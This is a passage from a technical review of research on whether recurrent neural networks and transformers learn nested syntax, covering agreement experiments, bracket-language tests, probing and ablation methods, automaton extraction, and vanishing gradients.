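Here S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. The noun and verb from the same S must agree. The second option in the first rule puts a sentence between a noun and its verb, which adds a level of nesting, so the average depth is $1/(1-p_1)$. The other two rules put an average of $p_2/(1-p_2)$ fillers in front of each noun and verb, which makes a sentence longer without adding nesting.

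Each probability could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which gave nine training sets of a million words each. The researchers removed the longest and deepest 5% of sentences, then trained six types of network to predict the next word: simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and three designs meant to favour nesting. One of these, the ordered-neurons LSTM, updates its cell so that some parts tend to change more slowly than others. The other two, the stack-RNN and the stack-LSTM, add a stack with gradual push and pop operations, much like Bernardy's RUSS.

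All sentences in a test set had the same nesting depth $d$, from 1 to 10, and the same spacing $s$, the number of fillers between one noun or verb and the next. The spacings were 1 to 16 and 32, which gave 170 test sets of 1,000 sentences each. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

The number of words between the outermost noun and its verb is

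$$2(d-1) + (2d-1)s.$$

The longest distance between a subject and its verb is 32 both for a single pair with 32 fillers and for six nested pairs with two fillers in each gap. The design can therefore vary the nesting depth while keeping the longest distance the same.

### Longer distances but not deeper nesting

All six types of network could handle longer distances than they had seen in training, at least at small depths. With a single noun and verb, the LSTM trained with both probabilities at 0.5 handled a spacing of up to 32 in the test, compared with a maximum of 16 in training. None of the networks generalised systematically to deeper nesting.

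The stack-LSTM came closest. It was perfect at almost all depths and spacings within the training limits, and it handled longer distances at depths of up to three. But unlike RUSS, which also has a stack, it did not generalize to depths greater than those in training. One possible reason is that a stack-LSTM also has an ordinary hidden state, so it can learn to handle the training sentences partly without the stack, in a way that may not work on deeper sentences.

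The LSTMs also did poorly at some combinations of depth and spacing even when each was below its training maximum. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a warning against judging a network by its perplexity. However, these combinations were often also new to the networks. A sentence with five nested pairs and 16 fillers in every gap has 152 words between the first noun and the last verb, far more than any training sentence contained.

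The training may have made deep nesting harder to learn, because at most about 3% of sentences were five levels deep, even with $p_1$ at 0.5, and the error signal went back no more than 32 words. The researchers also chose among networks by their perplexity on sentences like those in training, whereas Bernardy, like Bhattamishra and colleagues, chose by results on deeper strings. The failure therefore shows that ordinary training did not teach deep nesting to networks with at most 32 units per layer, but not that such networks are unable to represent it.

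### The innermost and outermost verbs

Scoring each verb separately showed where the errors were. With a spacing of two, most of the LSTMs got the innermost verb right in much deeper sentences than those in training. The LSTM trained with both probabilities at 0.5 also did well on the outermost verb in sentences more than five levels deep, but poorly on the verbs in the middle.

The innermost verb is easy because it agrees with the most recent noun. For the outermost verb, a network can store the first item and count the open pairs, a shortcut Bernardy suspected his LSTM used. Lakretz and colleagues found some support for this in an LSTM's cell state, where the main direction of change behaved like a counter.

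These two easy verbs can make an average look better than it should. A network that gets both right and guesses the others has an expected accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{d}.$$

That is 67% at depth six and 60% at depth ten, so an average above 50% on deeper sentences is no evidence that a network has learned the general rule.

People have a similar weakness. They often accept a sentence with two nested relative clauses when its middle verb is missing, but not when either of the other verbs is missing.

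To find out where the LSTM stored each noun's number, the researchers switched off one hidden unit at a time (ablation) and retested the network at depths of one to five. Switching off unit 23 brought accuracy close to or below chance on the outermost verb at every depth from two to five, and on some of the middle verbs. This happened only when the verb's noun was singular, which suggests that the network defaults to the plural without this unit. Switching off any single unit had less effect on the innermost verb, so the network probably stores the latest noun's number in several units.

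Unit 23 could store whether each of three nouns was singular or plural. After the third noun, its value depended on all three, but the earlier nouns changed it less. This resembles the way Siegelmann and Sontag stored a stack in one number. The small differences are easy to lose, and with two nested pairs and 12 fillers in each gap, the unit no longer clearly separated singular from plural for the first noun by the time its verb was due.

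### Agreement in Wikipedia sentences

Earlier studies had tested agreement in natural text. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to read a Wikipedia sentence up to a present-tense verb and predict whether the verb was singular or plural. After about 121,500 training examples, the LSTM was wrong in only 0.83% of about 1.2 million test cases.

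Most of these cases were easy, though, since an LSTM that received only the common nouns was wrong in just 4.2% of them. The hard cases contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, such as *cabinet* in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". With four attractors, the full LSTM's error rate rose to 17.6%, and the nouns-only networks' error rate rose to as much as 84%.

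A network trained only to predict the next word did much worse, making errors in 6.78% of all cases and doing worse than chance on the hardest ones. A far larger LSTM from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units, still had an error rate of 28.5% when there was a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word does not teach a network this kind of dependency well enough.

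Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained LSTMs to predict the next word in about 80 million words of Wikipedia text in each of four languages. To rule out help from meaning, they also replaced the content words in the test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The table gives accuracy in percent, on the original sentences first and then on the nonsense versions:

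| Language | Original sentences in the test | LSTM | LSTM that sees only five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.8 / 78.0 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 70.2 / 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 90.9 / 77.5 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 / 88.8 | 91.5 / 85.7 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, only two or three points above the LSTM. The new English LSTM nearly matched the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically for agreement, when tested on their sentences. The earlier failure therefore did not reflect a general limit of next-word prediction, and Gulordava and colleagues attribute the improvement to careful tuning.

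The last column weakens the result as evidence of long-distance memory, because in Hebrew and Russian a network with access to only five words came within about five points of the full LSTM. The English figures also come from very few sentences, so each original sentence accounts for 2.4 points.

### Attractors are not levels of nesting

A network can score well on sentences with many attractors without being able to handle deep nesting. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two attractors but only one subject and one verb, like a single pair of brackets with distracting words inside. A network needs to store the subject's number and ignore the later nouns. "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill" has only one attractor, but *article* and *lists* form a second pair inside the first.

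Linzen and colleagues found that, with exactly one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause introduced by a word such as *that*, and 25% if this word was missing. One attractor in a clause without *that* caused more errors than four attractors did on average. The missing word also makes the start of the clause harder to recognise, so nesting may not be the only reason for the errors. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) adds that LSTMs did poorly in a 2018 study on sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", a type that is rare in ordinary text. It does not attribute this to nesting alone.

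If researchers score only the main verb, a network can often succeed by making that verb agree with the first noun in the sentence. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) therefore recommends scoring every verb.

Linzen and colleagues had already seen a network get the inner verb wrong in a sentence they made up, which began "The houses that the man from the office across the street". The next verb has to agree with *man*. The network correctly favoured a singular verb right after *man*, but switched to favouring a plural one as the phrase went on.

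### Two units that carry number over long distances

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked inside the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. It has 1,300 hidden units in two layers. Switching off each one in turn, they found two that were essential when another noun came between the subject and the verb. The table shows accuracy on the verb *greet*:

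| Start of the sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |

Unit 776 encodes the plural and unit 988 the singular. Ten other units encode number, but they switch to the number of each new noun, so they help only if no other noun comes between the subject and its verb.

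The two long-range number units use their gates the same way as an LSTM cell that stores the type of an open bracket. Another unit, 1150, is active from the main subject until its verb, even when a clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number from later nouns. Lakretz and colleagues see this as evidence that the network uses sentence structure and not only superficial rules.

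But a network with so few long-range units should have trouble when two long dependencies are open at once. If the outer noun's number already occupies these units, only the short-range units are left to store the inner noun's number, and another noun can overwrite it there. The inner verb should therefore be harder for the network than the outer one, although it is closer to its noun.

### A comparison with people

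In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction on an Italian LSTM and on 61 Italian-speaking students. They first confirmed that the mechanism appears in more than one network. In 20 Italian LSTMs, switching off two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy to chance when the subject was plural and the noun after it was singular.

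The main experiment used four types of sentence. In the successive ones, the first verb comes before the second subject, so only one dependency is open at a time. The long ones add a phrase with a third noun between the second subject and its verb. The results below are for this verb when the two subjects differ in number:

| Type | Example, translated | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, successive | The son says that the boy loves | almost no errors | few errors |
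| Long, successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | almost no errors | few errors |
| Short, nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than on the outer verb |
| Long, nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

As predicted, the LSTM failed on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, usually giving it the number of the outer noun. It did better than chance on the outer verb, which is farther from its noun. People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. The longer inner dependency significantly increased the difference in errors between matching and mismatched subjects for the LSTM, but not for people.

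The terms "above chance" and "below chance" make the difference between people and the network sound clearer than it is. The students were only just above chance on the hardest sentences (p = 0.028), and they had a different task. The LSTM had to prefer one form of the verb to another, while the students saw sentences one word at a time, at two words a second, and had to report whether each was acceptable. Their error rate is the share of number mistakes they missed, so a general tendency to answer "incorrect" would also have lowered it.

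Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the LSTM and people may differ only in degree. The LSTM can handle one long dependency but fails at two, while people may not fail until there are three. The experiment included no sentences with three long dependencies, so it cannot show whether this is true.

### Transformers and the effect of practice

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, found a similar failure in four sizes of GPT-2, an early large language model, even though transformers' attention mechanism should keep them from running out of number units in the same way. On short nested sentences in English, the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. Adding a three-word phrase, such as "near the cabinet" in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", pushed them below chance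 in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on both sides of it were plural. The English LSTM failed in this condition and in the reverse one, where the inner subject was plural and the nouns on both sides were singular.

In short nested sentences, the same English LSTM made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, while the Italian LSTM had done the opposite. The prediction about long inner dependencies therefore held in both languages, but inner verbs were harder in general only in Italian.

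In 2022 Andrew Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unfair. The students had received instructions, a practice block of 40 sentences at the start of each session and feedback after every one of their 540 test sentences, while the models had received only the start of each sentence. Lampinen tested the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, a transformer, with a few example sentences before each test sentence. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), the smaller model did at least as well as people with only two examples, and the larger one did better on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both models considerably.

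Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that people were near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after the practice block, so people's advantage over the untrained models seems to have depended at least partly on experience with the task.

His reply does not settle the question for recurrent networks, because Chinchilla is a transformer and none of these studies gave an LSTM comparable practice. The evidence for the LSTM's failure is also stronger than a low score alone, because the researchers predicted the failure from the small number of long-range units before the test.

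### Later tests

More recent work mostly tests large language models, and on harder questions than agreement. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models who did what in sentences with one to six nested clauses. Without extended reasoning, three models from 2024–2025 fell from about 80% accuracy with one clause to between 24% and 52% with six. With three or more clauses, they were more accurate when the events were plausible than when they were implausible, such as a waiter delivering mail, so part of their accuracy came from guessing what usually happens. Reasoning versions of the models were more accurate. Agreement tests prevent models from guessing from plausibility when every noun is a plausible subject for every verb.

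Researchers still use agreement as a test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies a 16-layer transformer using pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, and includes relative clauses among its tests. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes varying the nesting depth and the number of every noun, then comparing the probabilities of two verb forms. Its example is "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", followed by *was* or *were*.

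A network could still pass this example by remembering only the first noun, because *interviewed* and *criticised* have the same form in the singular and the plural. All three verbs show number in the present-tense version, "The report that the senators that the journalist interviews criticise is". The middle verb, *criticise*, is then the most informative, because its subject is plural while the first noun and the most recent noun are both singular.

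## Finding out which rule a network has learned

A network can close every bracket in a test correctly without using a stack, because simpler rules often give the same answers. The table shows which closing bracket four different rules give after some short prefixes:

| Prefix | Full stack | Stack with two slots | Match the last opening bracket | Match the last bracket opened at depth zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
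| `[ (` | `)` | `)` | `)` | `]` |
| `[ ( )` | `]` | `]` | `)` | `]` |
| `( [ ( )` | `]` | `]` | `)` | `)` |
| `[ ( ( ) )` | `]` | nothing left | `)` | `]` |

The two-slot stack drops its oldest item when a third bracket opens. The rule in the last column is the shortcut that makes last-bracket tests too easy.

The prefix `( [ ( )` rules out both shortcuts but not the two-slot stack. The prefix `[ ( ( ) )` rules out the two-slot stack, but a three-slot stack would pass all four rows. However deep the test strings go, a stack with just enough slots for them gives the same answers as an unlimited one, and so does every larger stack. Each number of slots corresponds to a different language, so infinitely many languages fit any finite set of results. More test strings help only if the competing rules give different answers on them.

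We can know that a network accepts exactly the right strings without knowing how it does so. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes the function a language model computes from the process that computes it. On Dyck-(k,m), for example, an LSTM can erase each bracket when it closes, while a two-layer linear network can leave old brackets in place and ignore them.

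### When a finite number of strings is enough

The problem is easier if the network is known to behave like a small finite automaton. By a standard theorem, if two automata with $p$ and $q$ states agree on all strings of up to $p+q-2$ symbols, they agree on every string. Parity needs two states, so if a network is known to behave like an automaton with at most ten states, testing it on all 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols would settle whether it computes parity.

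Testing every string up to the required length quickly becomes impractical for nested brackets. An automaton for Dyck-(2,3) needs 16 states, one for each of the 15 possible stacks and one for strings that are already invalid. Telling it apart from every other 16-state automaton would require testing all strings of up to 30 symbols, of which there are more than $10^{18}$. The test scores also don't show how many states the network uses.

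Training can nevertheless find the exact rule from short strings. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a simple recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on all parity strings of up to ten symbols, and it remained correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. To see how this happened, they extracted an automaton from the network, treating two prefixes as the same state if they led to the same hidden state. Early in training, nearly every prefix had its own state, so the network had in effect memorised the training strings. Later, states merged until only a finite number remained, and the network became correct at all lengths at about the same time. All 103,460 pairs of prefixes that merged had the same correct answers after every possible continuation. The final automaton had more than two states, but removing the redundant ones gave exactly the automaton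 for parity.

Their explanation is that, when two prefixes require the same answers and their hidden states are already close, moving the states together is often the fastest way to reduce the error. In their simplified model, the two states merge if

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the shorter prefix, $N$ is the number of continuations that follow both prefixes in the training data, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $G$ is a number below 1 that reflects the size of the initial weights, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network. Long prefixes, more training strings and smaller initial weights therefore all favour merging.

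Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. All the networks fitted their training strings, but on strings of 100 symbols some were perfect and others did no better than chance. This difference could not be predicted from their training scores. They found similar results with randomly generated automata, so the same process might work for brackets with a depth limit, but not for brackets without one.

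### Sennhauser and Berwick's experiment

Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, tried to determine whether an LSTM learns the rules of nesting or only statistical regularities. They generated a million 100-symbol strings with two types of bracket, and used half for training and half for testing. They varied the grammar's probabilities from string to string to get a wider range of distances and depths. The network read a prefix and had to predict which of the two closing brackets came next, so guessing would be right half the time. With 50 hidden units, the LSTM was wrong in 0.38% of cases, and about 20 units were enough for an error rate of 1%.

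They then trained networks on only part of the range and tested them on the rest. They divided the examples either by distance or by depth, which here means the greatest depth reached between a bracket and its partner:

| Test | Distances in training | Depths in training |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interpolation | 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on | odd numbers |
| Random interpolation | a random half | a random half |
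| Extrapolation | below 11 | below 13 |

With ten hidden units and regular interpolation, the error rate was on average 5.4 times as high on held-out distances as on familiar ones, and 5.9 times as high on held-out depths. In networks with many units, the interpolation error was 8.1 to 14.3 times as high. Random interpolation and extrapolation gave much worse results. The gap appeared consistently over 100 runs, so it was not due to unlucky initial weights.

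These ratios are large partly because the networks made so few errors on familiar cases. A network with an error rate of 0.38% on familiar distances could make 14.3 times as many errors on new ones and still be right about 95% of the time, which would mean that much of what it had learned carried over.

### What the networks remembered

Sennhauser and Berwick also froze the trained networks and used probes to examine their states. One probe, a single layer of weights, estimated the current nesting depth. Its estimates were off by an average of 7.04 levels for a network with two hidden units and 1.34 levels for one with 50. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the networks preserved the depth only marginally.

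But the task does not require the depth. The network only has to predict which closing bracket comes next, so it needs only the top item of the stack. A linear probe can also fail to recover the depth from a perfect stack. In Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding, a stack of one bracket is stored as 1/4 or 3/4, and a stack of two as 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 or 15/16. The values for the two depths are interleaved, so no weighted sum can separate them. The poor estimates are therefore little evidence against a stack. Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs, which did have to predict when a string could end, kept an exact count.

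The other probe was a second LSTM trained to reproduce the earlier symbols from the state of a network with 20 units. It got the type of the fourth-to-last symbol wrong less than 1.8% of the time when that symbol was a bracket that was still open, and 33% of the time when it belonged to a pair that had already closed. About ten symbols back, the probe did no better than chance on the types of closed brackets. The network had kept the types of open brackets, which it still needed, and discarded those of closed ones, as a stack does.

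Sennhauser and Berwick accept that the network had learned which symbols were relevant, but argue that it did so without hierarchical rules. This is possible at short distances, because only three symbols follow the fourth-to-last one, and they can form at most 64 combinations. A network could memorise which of these leave the bracket open. The result for the fourth-to-last symbol is therefore consistent with either a stack or a memorised list of short patterns.

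### The argument from poor generalisation

Sennhauser and Berwick argue that an LSTM would generalise if it had learned the correct rules. Because it generalises poorly, they conclude that it has not learned them, and suggest that it has learned a "sequential statistical approximation" instead.

The argument rules out an exact, unbounded rule, but it does not show that the network has no stack. An LSTM with 12 working stack slots would have the right structure within a bounded range, and the extrapolation test could not distinguish it from a network that had memorised patterns.

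The interpolation results are stronger evidence because they count against even an exact stack of limited depth. A string that nests 15 deep passes through a depth of 14, so a network with an exact stack for 15 levels can also handle 14. It should not make more errors at even depths just because training scored only odd ones. The results don't rule out an approximate stack, which stores the open brackets in order but not quite reliably. Training would reduce such a stack's errors in familiar cases and might leave more of them in others.

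Sennhauser and Berwick also found that the number of hidden units needed to keep errors below 5% grew exponentially with distance and depth. The task itself needs much less memory, so the number of units a network needed in training is not a lower bound on what the task requires. In a string of 100 symbols, at most 50 brackets can be open at once if all of them are to close, and 50 bits can record their types. Yellin and Weiss (2021) point out in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* that the construction by Hewitt and colleagues needs far fewer units. With two types of bracket, it takes two units per level, so 50 units are enough for 25 levels. Sennhauser and Berwick suggest that the extra units help training avoid poor solutions.

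Training did not reliably find good solutions in this experiment. The researchers got consistently good results on strings of 100 symbols only after first training on strings of 50, and small networks failed to converge at all on the reduced training sets. A failed run shows only that this training did not produce the right rule, and an LSTM may still be able to learn it. Hewitt and colleagues' later LSTMs, for example, closed brackets almost without error, although the brackets were nested at most five levels deep.

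### Probes and control tasks

A successful probe can also mislead, because it may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model made of LSTM layers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

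| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise so much that its accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

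*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks are too unlike the real task. A word like *love* can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label.

Random labels for each symbol would be too easy to learn for brackets, because two types of bracket give only four symbols. The greater danger with a depth probe is that it relies on position in the string. Depth is always even after an even number of symbols, and in strings of fixed length it tends to rise and then fall. A probe that uses only position could therefore do better than the baseline Sennhauser and Berwick used, which always guesses the average depth.

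*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would solve this problem, although its probes are for transformers. The control trains a second probe on labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position. With brackets, shuffling would keep the same set of depths at each position but break the link between each string and its depth. If the original probe does much better than the second, it is using more than the position.

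A network may not use the information a probe finds in it, even when the probe is selective. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with LSTMs that read sentences in both directions and had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, all main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Chance was 50%.

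Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. In a related comparison, accuracy on tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0% when the researchers started from random word vectors instead. Networks in bracket experiments usually learn their symbol vectors from scratch, which removes this source of information. But a network can still store information, such as the nesting depth, without using it to choose a closing bracket.

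### Changing the state and watching the output

Testing whether a network uses some part of its state requires changing that part. Ablation is a crude way to do this. Lakretz and colleagues, for example, switched off unit 23. If only some answers get worse, those answers depend on the unit. If nothing changes, the unit may still matter, because other units may hold the same information. If many answers get worse, the network may now be in a state that never occurs in normal use.

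A more specific intervention can test whether certain units store the type of the outer bracket. One can run the network on `[ (` and on `( (`, then copy the values of those units from the second run into the first. If the network now completes the first string with `) )` instead of `) ]`, those units control how it closes the outer bracket. The inner bracket should be unaffected, and the same change should work in other strings.

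Copying the entire state (in an LSTM, both the cell and the hidden vector $h_t$) would prove nothing, because the network would then have to behave as if it had read `( (`.

### Why single components can mislead

Looking at one component without changing it is riskier still. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this in transformers trained on bracket strings with a depth limit. Earlier work had found a stack-like attention pattern, in which the network chose a closing bracket by attending mainly to the most recent open one. It is risky to take this pattern as a sign that a network has learned nesting, or its absence as a sign that it has not.

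Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not have the stack-like pattern. The patterns also depended on the random initial weights. On one test prefix, the average squared difference between the patterns of two trained networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on the design, compared with 2.85 for two random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth.

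They also proved that a transformer can generate correctly nested strings of any length while giving equal attention to every earlier symbol. This works if each closing bracket cancels its partner. Let $u$ be what a symbol contributes to the sum that the second layer computes. For every matching pair,

$$u(\text{opening}) + u(\text{closing}) = 0.$$

Each bracket's contribution to the sum reflects its type and depth. After `( [ ]`, the contributions of the square brackets cancel, leaving only that of the round bracket. The sum therefore contains the whole stack, and later parts of the network can read the top item from it. The attention pattern is the same for every string, so it contains no information about nesting.

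Weights can be equally uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers can share any chosen weight matrix and still compute different functions.

The theorems cover only transformers, but a recurrent network could store brackets in a similar way, by adding a vector to its state when a bracket opens and subtracting the same vector when it closes. If each vector is spread over many units, no single unit stores a particular bracket, so a search for such a unit will fail even though the network has an exact stack.

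### Extracting an automaton by grouping states

Another approach is to translate the whole network into a readable automaton. Researchers have done this since the early 1990s by grouping similar hidden states and treating each group as one state of the automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network must organise its states to match a regular language's automaton if it learns that language robustly. The paper uses the grouping method to build automata that turn one string into another.

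In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested how reliable the method is. They used seven small regular languages of 0s and 1s and a type of recurrent network that multiplies its hidden units by its inputs. After training the networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, they recorded the hidden states and divided them into a chosen number of groups. For each group and input symbol, they kept only the most common next group. They then merged groups that behaved identically.

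For each language, 130 automata were extracted using different initial states and numbers of groups. On average, 75% were correct, from 50% for the hardest language to 100% for the easiest. Using too few groups was a common cause of failure.

However, the extracted automaton can be more accurate than the network. In one language, an odd number of consecutive 1s must be followed by an even number of 0s. After ten passes through the training data, a network got 99% of the short strings right but only 9% of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton extracted from it was already correct. After 40 passes, the network got all the short strings right and 81% of the long ones.

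The extraction method probably corrects the network's errors. In the network, small deviations can build up over 200 steps until the state is wrong. The automaton moves to an exact state after every symbol and ignores the less common transitions, so deviations cannot build up. A correct automaton therefore shows that the network's states are organised roughly correctly, but not that the network follows the rule on long strings.

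### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) kept the automaton closer to the network by using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton through two kinds of query. The first checks whether a particular string belongs to the language, which is determined by whether the network accepts or rejects it. The second checks whether a proposed automaton is completely correct and, if not, returns a string on which it fails.

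Nobody can check every string to answer the second question, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer:

1. They divide the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and derive a rough automaton from them.
2. They compare it with the automaton that L\* has proposed and look for a string on which the two disagree.
3. They run that string through the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions and compare again.

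Every counterexample is therefore a real string that the automaton and the network classify differently, and each state of the final automaton was needed to account for some actual input. But the process can stop when the two automata match each other while both still differ from the network on untested strings.

The method worked well on small random languages, and in 36 of 54 experiments it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. It is harder to apply to complicated networks. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that, for most types of network, extraction by grouping states also gets worse as the language gets more complex. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or even infinite alphabets.

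Weiss and colleagues also tried balanced brackets with letters between them. They used only one type of bracket, so counting is enough to recognize balanced strings. A two-layer GRU and a two-layer LSTM learned about 44,600 training strings perfectly, with nesting up to 11 levels. During extraction, every proposed automaton was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, up to depth eight. Then the method found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, despite its perfect score in training.

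A reader can infer the general rule from a series of automata that handle increasingly deep nesting, but no single automaton contains that rule. The automata also grow much faster with two types of bracket. Tracking brackets nested up to eight deep takes nine states for one type and 511 for two.

Yellin and Weiss therefore look for the pattern by which each automaton grows into the next, and convert it into a context-free grammar. They tried this on small LSTMs trained on 15 languages and recovered 10 of the grammars correctly, including those for Dyck-2 and Dyck-4. The grammar for Dyck-3 was partly correct.

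The LSTMs may still have learned rules that work only to a limited depth, because the method takes just the first few automata from the network and assumes that their pattern continues forever. Yellin and Weiss note that it can find a perfect grammar even if the network generalises badly.

### Searching for strings that fail

A single wrong answer proves that a network doesn't follow the exact rule, but random strings are a poor way to find one. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method took less than two seconds to find that the network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. A random search found no counterexample in 400 seconds. In the bracket experiment, L\* with random strings learned only two levels of nesting from the GRU and three from the LSTM, compared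 with eight from each with the guided search.

The search did not produce a useful automaton for the email network. After about three minutes, L\* had proposed one with 134 states, but the automaton's accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. They report that such cases are common, even among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

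For nested brackets, one can aim the search at particular shortcuts. One can start with a prefix such as `( [ ( )`, on which both shortcuts in the first table give the wrong answer, then lengthen the part inside the square bracket, for example to `( [ ( ) ( ) ( )`, and then add more open brackets in front. If the network starts to fail at a particular distance or depth, that shows where its rule departs from the intended one. An average over random strings would not show this.

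## Finding out why a network fails the test

When a network closes brackets correctly over short distances but fails over long distances or in deep nesting, the failure has four possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. For example, more training will not help a network that cannot represent the rule.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The network cannot represent the solution | No weights written by hand pass the test, and a proof or a count of the available states explains why |
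| Training does not reach the solution | Hand-written weights pass with a low loss, but trained networks still make errors on the training strings, or succeed only from some random starts |
| The training objective favours another solution | A network that fails the test has a training loss as low as the correct network's, or lower, and training that starts from the correct weights moves away from them |
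| The state drifts on long inputs | The network is right at the training lengths, but on longer strings its state takes values that never occurred in training |

Hand-written weights help test for the first three causes. If a network with these weights passes the test, it can represent the solution, and its loss shows whether the objective favors those weights. Shakerinava and colleagues' two-layer networks are a clear case of the second cause, because they could represent a solution that training from a random start missed. Causes can also combine. A counter that leaks slightly will drift on long strings, and it may leak because making it exact would have barely improved the objective.

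### Why the learning signal fades with distance

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. When a network closes a bracket wrongly, the way it read the opening bracket affects that error only through all the states in between. Take a simple network with one unit:

$$h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + u x_t)$$

The slope of tanh where its output is $h_t$ is $1-h_t^2$, so a small change in $h_{t-1}$ changes $h_t$ by $w(1-h_t^2)$ times as much. Over $T$ steps, these factors multiply:

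$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_0} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w\,(1-h_t^2)$$

If every factor is 0.9, the effect shrinks to $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ after ten steps and to $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ after 100. The learning signal from a bracket ten symbols back is then about 13,000 times as strong as that from a bracket 100 symbols back. This shrinkage is called the vanishing gradient problem. With factors of 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, which makes training unstable. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) credits these findings to Hochreiter (1991) and Bengio and colleagues (1994).

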